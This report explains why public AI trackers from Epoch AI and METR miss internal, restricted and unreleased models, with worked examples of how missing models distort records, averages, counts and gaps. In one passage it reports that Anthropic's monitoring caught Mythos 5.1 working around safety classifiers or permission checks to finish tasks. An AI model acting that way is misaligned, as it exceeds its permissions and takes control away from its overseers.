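# Internal, unreleased and non-Western AI systems missing from public trackers

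## What public AI trackers record

A public tracker of AI progress is a regularly updated public record of AI systems or their measured performance. Researchers, journalists and governments use trackers to find out how fast AI models are improving, how much computing power developers use to train them, and which companies and countries lead. A tracker can be a catalogue with one row per model, an index that combines many test results into one number, or a chart that follows a single measurement across successive models. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a large catalogue and a separate index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a prominent chart called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

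Outsiders build all three trackers, and they can record only systems that they can find and date. For the index and the chart, someone must also test the system. These requirements leave out some systems, including models that companies use only internally, models withheld from the public, government systems, and models that developers announce where the trackers' staff seldom look.

### Epoch AI's model database

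By Epoch AI's count, the database held 3,731 models in late November 2026. Each row lists a model's name, developer, country and date. It also lists technical details, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), where Epoch can find or work them out.

The bar for entry is low. Epoch AI asks for reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, for a learning component, and for actual training, which excludes purely theoretical designs. Within the database Epoch then marks out smaller groups, and most published trends rest on these. A "notable" model, in Epoch AI's short definition, meets at least one of four tests:

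- it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark (a standard test with a score);
- other researchers have cited it heavily, with over 1,000 citations;
- it has historical relevance;
- it has significant use, which means over a million monthly users.

In its fuller documentation, Epoch AI instead sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and adds a cost test. Training must have cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff may also include a model if they judge it as notable as the others. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

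Two further groups depend on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields gives the rule as the top five instead, so anyone who uses the label should check which rule produced it. "Large-scale" models are those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use. The November count had 1,128 notable models, 138 frontier models and 521 models that used, or may have used, at least 10^23 FLOP in training.

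Developers often do not publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, is an easy case. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A second estimate uses the hardware. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth, and both are well above the large-scale threshold.

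Much less information is available about most recent commercial models. Epoch AI labels its confidence in each compute estimate. "Confident" values should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 30. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. When even that kind of information is missing, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. It warns against using those values to study how compute relates to benchmark results, because the reasoning would be circular.

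How complete is all this? Epoch AI calls the list non-exhaustive. Its staff follow papers, press releases and news, and an automated search looks for new models each week through Google. Major models should appear within two weeks of release, while for less prominent ones, Epoch AI concedes, the delay may extend to months. Its statement of coverage for 13 June 2026, when the database held 3,545 models, goes by field and period:

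| Period | Epoch AI's own judgement | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | Most thorough for language and vision, with a lag for the newest; likely worse in specialised fields such as audio generation | 1,801 language, 536 vision |
| 2010–2018 | Fair for language and vision, but less thorough | 131 language, 152 vision |
| Before 2010 | Quite sparse, especially outside deep learning | 215 in all fields |

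About half of the database consists of language models from roughly the last eight years. This may accurately reflect where the activity was, or it may partly reflect where Epoch looked. The counts alone are not enough to tell which.

Epoch AI's charts show fewer models than its database contains. Its interactive explorer includes only models for which Epoch has estimates to plot, whether of compute, parameters or dataset size. In the November count, Epoch had a training-compute figure for 1,429 models, or 38%, so a chart of training compute over time leaves out the other 2,302 models in the database.

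### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A catalogue cannot rank models by ability, and single benchmarks do so only for a while, because models soon score close to 100% and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that the expected score is

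expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a model with an ECI of 140 should get 25% and one with 150 should get 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty with a shallow slope, the same two models should get 39% and 59%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, provided that other models link the tests they took. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch pins it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. (Anthropic computes an internal version, the AECI, which adds private benchmarks and is not on the same scale.)

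Each data point in the ECI consists of a named model, a release date, a score and a margin of error. OpenAI's o1, for instance, has a release date of 17 December 2024 and a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. The index uses published scores, which Epoch AI takes from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and it needs no compute estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report selectively and can tune models to do well on benchmarks. It sees some evidence that such tuning is more common in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), a caution that applies to many Chinese models.

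A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its test scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Epoch AI's description of the method. This rule excludes models that fail almost every test, and would also exclude a model so strong that it nearly maxed out every test. Epoch's staff also put frontier models first, which leaves coverage of smaller ones "spottier", according to a comment written on Epoch's behalf in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

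Epoch AI fits its trend line only to models that set a new best score. Using data from 1 September 2026, it put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The line is based on thirteen models, ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Dozens of other models from the same two years have scores but are not included in the fit.

### METR's time-horizon chart

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually works for much less time than that.

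To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

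*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, covered 13 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. By late 2026 the quoted doubling time was four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart.

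Each point on this chart takes far more work than a row in a database. METR must get working access to the model, connect it to software that lets it use tools, test it on a small set of tasks, launch roughly a thousand runs, and then have people check the suspicious ones for cheating. METR estimates that this takes at least one to two weeks. For an open-weight model, it must also find a company that will host the model reliably and keep no copy of the data, because the tasks are private. METR can also lose access to older models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which moved to a larger set of tasks, re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

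METR warns readers, "You shouldn't treat our reporting as a complete record of the most capable models." In early September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. All three were public, and Epoch's index had scores for each of them (for Grok 4.3, in its beta version). METR also regarded any value above 16 hours on its chart as unreliable with the tasks it then had. Newsroom America reports that METR published an update in November with far longer and more open-ended tasks. The evidence still comes from "public models", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

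### Where a model drops out

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. If a company's engineers begin to write code with a new language model and nobody outside hears of it, no tracker can list the model, because even Epoch's least demanding rule requires documentation that it exists. The same would be true of a secret model in a government agency. In practice, trackers might also miss a model that its maker announced openly, but only in a language or on a platform that Epoch's searches do not reach.

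On 1 June the company announces the model and lets twenty chosen firms use it, which makes it a restricted release (access for selected partners or evaluators only). Epoch can now add the model to its database, which has an "Unreleased" label for models the public cannot use. Qualifying as notable is harder, because such a model lacks a million monthly users and probably has few citations. It would have to qualify through a benchmark record, its cost or the staff's discretion, and the evidence for the first two would come largely from the company. METR could test the model only with the company's help, and METR's stated policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public.

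Anyone can buy access from 1 September, but testers may be busy with better-known models. Some systems also have no suitable test. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, so there is no obvious way to use them to rate a robot's control system or a model that predicts protein shapes. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

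If the tests go ahead and the results are good, the model will appear in the index and on METR's chart. It will still be missing from every trend in training compute if the company never reveals the model's size, training data or hardware and Epoch finds no basis for an estimate.

| How far the model has got | Epoch's database | ECI | METR's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to outsiders | Absent | Absent | Absent |
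| Known, but closed to the public | Present if documented | Possible in principle, if enough scores come out | Absent under METR's stated policy |
| Open to the public, untested | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Tested, but with no compute estimate | Present, but missing from compute charts | Present | Present |

Exact dates can also be missing. If Epoch AI knows only a model's year, it enters 1 July as the date, which can be wrong by up to half a year.

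### Public frontier, internal frontier and release lag

The public frontier is the best measured performance, at a given date, among the models that a tracker includes. The internal frontier is the best performance at that date among all existing models, including those that no outsider can use. (Both terms concern performance, whereas Epoch's label "frontier model" concerns only training compute.) The internal frontier covers the public models as well, so it can't be lower than the public frontier, except through measurement error. On 1 August, for example, the imaginary model is in use at its own company and twenty others, while the charts show an older model in the lead. Each tracker also has its own public frontier, as the models missing from METR's tracker show.

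Release lag is the time between a capability existing inside a developer and its appearing in a model that the public can use. The figure means little unless the starting event is specified. For the imaginary model, the lag is six months from the end of training, about five from the first internal use and three from the announcement. Epoch's database would not settle the matter, since Epoch AI defines its date column as one that may hold a publication, announcement or release date, and none of these shows when the model first worked. Slow testing is a separate delay and does less harm to the record. The ECI places a model at its release date however late the scores arrive, so the point eventually appears in the right place, but the chart never shows the imaginary model's lag from March to September.

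## Which trends a missing model changes

A missing model distorts some of the statistics that trackers publish and leaves others exactly as they were. Four of them need separate treatment:

- the record series, meaning the sequence of models that each set a new best score;
- the average of a group, such as the mean score of all the models from one month;
- the count of models, for instance by country or by developer;
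- the gap between two groups, such as the distance from the best model of any kind to the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year is based on a record series, the easiest of the four to reason about.

### Removing one model from the record

A tracker's record on a given date, or its public frontier, is the highest score it has listed by then. Suppose the tracker misses a model with score *s*, and the best model it lists has score *R*. If *s* is higher than *R*, the published record is too low by *s* − *R*. If *s* is lower, the record is still correct, however many such models are missing. Missing models can therefore make a record too low but never too high.

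Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro set a record when it was released on 18 November 2025. Its ECI is 153.06 in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, compared with 150.29 for the previous record-holder, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. If Google had kept the model private, the record would have stayed at 150.29, which is 2.8 points too low, for another 23 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during that time, but its ECI of 149.97 is slightly below GPT-5 Pro's. The record would have been correct again on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (153.31) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07). At 14 points a year, 2.8 points is about ten weeks of progress.

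The 2.8 is a rough figure. Epoch refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores shift a little each time. The same two models scored 153.43 and 150.48 in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led, which its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July. Those scores make the error almost 3 points. The 90% intervals of the two scores also overlap. The example also assumes that removing Gemini 3 Pro would leave the other scores unchanged, but they would shift slightly because Epoch estimates all the scores together.

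Removing Gemini 3 Pro hardly changes the fitted trend. A straight line through all thirteen record-setters rises by 14.18 points a year, compared with 14.25 without Gemini 3 Pro. The line is also slightly higher without it, because Gemini 3 Pro scored about a point below the line. One missing model has little effect on the slope, which depends more on whether the release lag grows or shrinks over time.

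### The same hole in an average, a count and a gap

The example also includes an invented open-weight model that scores 148 and came out on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the four statistics when a tracker has both models, when it lacks only Gemini 3 Pro, and when it lacks only the invented model.

| Statistic | Both present | Gemini 3 Pro missing | Invented model missing |
|---|---|---|---|
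| Record on 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 150.3 | 153.1 |
| Average ECI of November's models | 149.4 | 148.4 | 149.7 |
| Number of models from November | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, 18 November | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

Only the record is the same with and without the invented model. Leaving out a model lowers the count by one, however good or bad the model is, and this matters most where there are few models. Google, for example, has two of the thirteen record-setters and would have one if either were missing. The same applies to a country with only a few listed models. Leaving out a model can raise or lower an average, which stays the same only if the missing score equals it.

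The measured gap between two groups can also be wrong in either direction: too small if the leader is missing, or too large if the trailing group's best model is missing. A missing model can therefore distort a comparison between open and closed models even if it makes no difference to the frontier. Here, the gap would look too large for 70 days, until Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 with an ECI of 148.2.

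Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the overall leader by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. To measure the delay, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as level with an old leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The delay grows to six months if the open model's central score has to beat the old leader's. Epoch cautions that the four-month and 8-point figures may both be too small, partly because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

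### Missing at random, or missing because of the score

Whether an analyst can correct for a missing model depends on why it is missing. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance that a value is absent doesn't depend on the value itself, once they have allowed for everything the dataset does record. (If the chance depends on nothing at all, as when somebody loses a page, the data are "missing completely at random.") Epoch covers small models less completely, and the ones it leaves out might be missing at random. If they are, on average, no better or worse than the small models it scores, an analyst who knows roughly how many are missing can give the scored ones extra weight and get an average that is about right.

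Losing a model at random rarely changes the record of which models led the index. In July the index covered 168 models, and 18 of them, counting GPT-4, had led it at some point. Deleting one model at random would therefore remove one of those 18 about one time in nine.

Data are missing not at random when the chance of absence depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. Reweighting the observed models can't correct for this. If every model above 155 stays private, giving more weight to the models at 150 won't show how far above 155 the private ones are. The analyst needs information from outside the dataset, such as a developer's own disclosures.

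When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it limited access to the model because of its capabilities. It claimed that the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" and wrote that models of this class had reached a threshold where they present significant risks. A developer that follows this reasoning will tend to withhold the models that would have set records, which distorts a tracker's data far more than if the same number of models were missing by accident.

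Not every withheld model is strong. Epoch also mentions commercial and competitive reasons for holding models back, and presumably companies sometimes drop a model because it turned out badly. A model dropped for that reason is also missing because of its value, but its value is at the bottom of the range, so leaving it out makes the average too high and doesn't change the record.

### Whether a rival's release fills the hole

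Gaps in the record probably close quickly because several companies are racing close together. If one hides its best model, another should soon release one as good. If Google had kept its model secret in November 2025, the record would have been set back by only 23 days. Epoch AI found that 17 models had led the index after GPT-4 up to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

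Autumn 2026 supplies another example of how close together the leaders are. By PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from another testing company. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The new model's lead over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was 5.2 points, which puts GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points above Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra was already out when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so keeping Fable private would have left the record on that test unchanged. (The comparison is OpenAI's own, and Fable's score covers 113 of the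 122 tasks.)

The seven-week median makes rivals look faster than they are, though. In Epoch's September table, the record changed twelve times after OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and in seven of those cases OpenAI beat its own record. A company that hides one model may well hide the next one too, so a better test is how long each record stood before a different company matched it. Calculated from the table, that median is about 15 weeks. The shortest wait was 16 days, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest was 216 days, for OpenAI's o3. This count excludes near matches such as xAI's Grok 4, which came within 0.2 points of o3 after twelve weeks and, for most purposes, could have stood in for o3 if o3 had been missing.

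A missing model can also leave a lasting gap if its developer is far ahead of the others. GPT-4 led for 352 days. If OpenAI had kept it and its later versions private, the best score from August 2023 until the end of February 2024 would have been 121.1, from Anthropic's Claude Instant, instead of GPT-4's 126.2. The index was rising by only about 6 points a year then, so the 5-point error equals about ten months of progress. Scores from 2023 are noisy, but the error is large enough that a good deal of noise would not eliminate it.

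The failure is more serious when several leading companies withhold models at once, because one company's release then can't make up for another's secrecy. The table shows what the record would have been on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with different models missing.

| Missing on 9 June 2026 | Best remaining model | ECI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
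| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| All three | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.9 |
| Every OpenAI and Anthropic model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 |

If only OpenAI holds back its newest models, the record is correct, and if only Anthropic does, it is off by less than a point. If both do, the error is 3.9 points, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate. The last row, an extreme case, has an error of nearly seven months. Small differences between the leaders shouldn't be treated as important here. In the July edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, so Fable 5 did not set a record and omitting it would have caused no error.

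If companies restrict models because of what the models can do, and rivals reach similar abilities at similar times, several companies may withhold models at once for the same reason. Something like this has happened in cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model in that field, as open only to organisations that apply through special programmes. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

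A missing model distorts a general index less, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and anyone can pay to use Fable. Fable is an imperfect substitute, though, because its safeguards can interfere with a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the earlier pair, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its index's tasks, and that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. In cybersecurity, the public versions are weaker by design, so a record built only from public models will be too low until one of the two companies opens access or a third developer releases a model as good as theirs.

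## Models used only inside the company that built them

A model used only inside the company that built it is harder to study than Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models, which the companies have named and approved customers can use. Outsiders usually learn about an internal model only when the company describes it, an employee talks to a journalist, or the model causes an incident.

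### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition excludes models that a company uses for its own work while also giving some outsiders access. For example, it would exclude Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic's staff used the model heavily and only certain customers had access, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

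An unreleased model can also exist, or even have users, without being in internal deployment. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers together with its public version, Fable 5.1, went through four situations that are easy to confuse:

- While training the model, Anthropic saved snapshots of it, often called checkpoints. Nobody need ever do any work with a checkpoint.
- In safety tests, experts in biological and chemical defence used an early snapshot without its safeguards to see how far it could help someone develop a weapon. They used the model only to measure it.
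- Anthropic's own employees gave the model real tasks, which is internal deployment. The company's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a task.
- Vetted individuals and organisations then got direct access to Mythos 5.1, which is a restricted release.

A company might keep its best model for itself to gain a competitive advantage. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. A model that can do some of their work helps its owner build the next model sooner, which can widen the leading company's lead. Companies might therefore release fewer models. Stix and colleagues forecast that a growing number of systems would be used only inside the companies that developed them, possibly for their whole service life. They had little direct evidence for this in 2025,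 and they acknowledge a "significant information gap" about what companies were doing internally.

### Anthropic's Model 1 and Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that fits the forecast. Its Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its models, describes two that it had not released. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely, inside the company or outside. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic says it has no current plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model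 2"*.

Anthropic began using Model 2 in stages. It first held a review, which was much shorter than its reviews before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. It then tried the model in parts of the company with better controls. Evidence for such an early review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, so even the developer may lack good measurements of a model when its staff begin to use it.

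The public found out later still. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic published the report on 14 August and that it covers the period to 15 July, so the information about what Anthropic had been using was already 30 days old when readers saw it.

The wait could be much longer for another model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but a model it never releases is not described until a risk report comes out. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, these reports are due every three to six months. If Anthropic's staff had started using a new model on 16 July, a day after the cut-off, and the next report followed that schedule, the public would first read about the model between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, four to seven months after its first use.

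### What CoBench tests

Anthropic rated Model 2 on two scales, which give different impressions of how big a step it was. The first, CoBench, tests whether a model can diagnose the root causes of technical problems that came up at Anthropic and that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. It regards 85% as the score of a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

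CoBench gives Anthropic more concrete evidence than it had in February, when most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year was about 8 points, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that uses values read off Anthropic's chart.

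### Why the two measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A point on an index and a percentage point on a test are different things, but the formula behind Epoch's index gives a rough conversion. Starting from Mythos 5's 50.3%, a gain of 1.5 index points would raise the score to about 58% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, or to about 53% on one as shallow as WeirdML. Model 2 got 62.8%. CoBench would have to be about two-thirds steeper than ARC-AGI for 1.5 points to account for all of that. (The calculation treats AECI points as if they were ECI points, so it can only be approximate.)

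Model 2's gain also depends on the starting model. It is 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 but only 8 over Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 scored 4.5 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a rise of about 1.6 index points would be enough to produce the smaller gain, so the two measures might hardly disagree if Mythos Preview is the starting model.

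Anthropic's filter also makes the gap look wider. If Anthropic began with 200 problems and removed 100 because Mythos Preview always solved them, and Model 2 solves those 100 as well, the two models' scores on the full set would be 77.4% and 81.4%, a gap of 4 points instead of 8. The filter is also a little unfair to Mythos Preview because it keeps only the problems that model sometimes fails, and Model 2 may fail different ones. But Mythos 5 could have benefited in the same way and still came last, so the filter probably isn't the whole explanation.

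Chance could explain some of the rest. If CoBench contained 100 problems, each score would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and Mythos 5's deficit against Mythos Preview would be very weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 problems, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the deficit would be harder to attribute to chance.

The most natural explanation for whatever remains is that Model 2 improved more at engineering than at other things, which would raise its score on a general index only a little. thezvi guesses that Anthropic left out a range of general skills because it wanted Model 2 for internal tasks, and so considers the 1.5 points an underestimate. Saturation could also shrink the AECI lead. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

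For a general index, the 1.5 points are the better guide, and Model 2 is a minor omission because Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 alone is nearly 3 points wide. CoBench is more relevant to a tracker of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the omission looks larger there. But CoBench covers only one part of research, finding the cause of a fault that colleagues have already explained. It doesn't test whether a model can choose a good question.

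### Exploratory model or the world's best?

Anthropic played down the importance of Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. But thezvi called Model 2 "the world's likely best model".

Both descriptions could be right, since Anthropic was explaining why it had made the model and thezvi was ranking it. But "exploratory" seems too modest. Companies presumably abandon most of the models they try, whereas Anthropic was relying heavily on this one internally for coding and for producing training data.

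Thezvi's ranking of Model 2 as the best in the world is harder to support. It was probably better than anything the public could use in mid-July, if its small lead over Mythos 5 was real, but the ranking also requires comparing it with other companies' internal models. OpenAI's Astra was a strong candidate for the top position, and OpenAI was slowing its release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

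thezvi also infers that, for internal purposes, Model 2 was several releases ahead. The reasoning is that Anthropic chose to compare it with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's statement was that Model 2 did *not* make a jump of that degree. This sets an upper limit on the improvement, and a small step would satisfy it just as well.

Any lead Model 2 had may not have lasted long. On 1 September Anthropic called the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its "latest and most capable large language model". If Anthropic was counting its internal models, the public had access to a more capable model than Model 2 within 48 days of the Risk Report's cut-off. Anthropic may have meant only its released models, in which case it is unclear which of the two was more capable.

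How much trackers miss also depends on why Anthropic withheld Model 2. thezvi suggests it might be too specialised, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Trackers miss least if it was too specialised, because either of the other reasons would probably lead Anthropic to withhold its strongest models again.

### What is known about OpenAI and Google

Outsiders have learned about OpenAI's internal models mainly from what the models did. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. She also attributes the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, is her example from Anthropic, where one of the company's mathematicians produced a proof with the help of a research version of Claude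 that the public can't use.

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped write it, so a correct proof is better evidence of ability than a company's description of its own product. But it is hard to plot on a chart, because a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the company used or how much of the work people did. To compare the model with others, a tracker would need to give them the same problems under similar conditions.

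The evidence about Google is older and less direct. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Figures like these measure how much work AI does. They don't show whether Google's best internal model was ahead of its best public one, because a company could generate a large share of its code with models it also sells to the public.

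### The debate over keeping future models internal

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Her sources described those models as far more powerful than anything the companies had released. People inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought researchers could solve the control problems.

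The account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, whom Mills describes as familiar with the internal debates. That many sources make it likely that the debates are real, but they are much weaker evidence for the size of the gap, because the report contains no measurements. "Far more powerful" could mean 3 points on Epoch's index or 15. Employees who are worried about safety may also be more willing than their colleagues to speak to a journalist. The 1.5 points that Anthropic reported for Model 2 don't contradict the sources, since that figure applies to the company's models in July and could be out of date by November.

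A company could support such a claim without releasing the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 in April, it published a chart in which the new model trailed Mythos Preview, then open only to a handpicked group of companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed or denied to Mills that its internal models were far ahead. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

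Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell the models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 and scans code for vulnerabilities, but only vetted users can work with Mythos 5.1 directly. Customers can't use Claude Security to give the model a mathematics problem or one of METR's tasks. If companies offered all their strongest models this way, the public would benefit from abilities that trackers could measure only with the companies' help.

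## Models and capabilities held back from release

After training, a new model usually goes first to the developer's staff, then to outside testers who look for dangers, then to selected partners, and finally to the public. The public version has safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The stages of access often overlap, and a developer can stop at any of them. A tracker that lists one date per model can record the date of only one stage.

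### Which step the trackers date

Epoch AI's table of index scores has one column for the date when a version came out and another for its publication date. The two usually agree. For OpenAI's o3, however, the publication date is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and the release date is 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. Epoch's record runs on release dates, which gives o1 a lead of a little over three months, the longest of any model except GPT-4. If Epoch moved o3 to its announcement date and changed nothing else, o1's lead would shrink to three days. (This assumes that the o3 of December was as good as the one OpenAI sold in April.)

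Neither column shows when a developer's staff began to use a model or when outsiders tested it. For example, the table has rows for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but both give the launch date, 23 April 2026. That date suits a record of what the public can buy, but it is the latest Epoch could have picked for a record of what exists.

### Claude Mythos Preview, step by step

Claude Mythos Preview probably has the fullest public history of any restricted model, partly because of a leak.

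| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a tracker could record by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gave its staff an early version | Nothing |
| March | METR tested an early version | Nothing |
| 26 March | Fortune reported the leak, and Anthropic confirmed that early-access customers were trying the model | A name |
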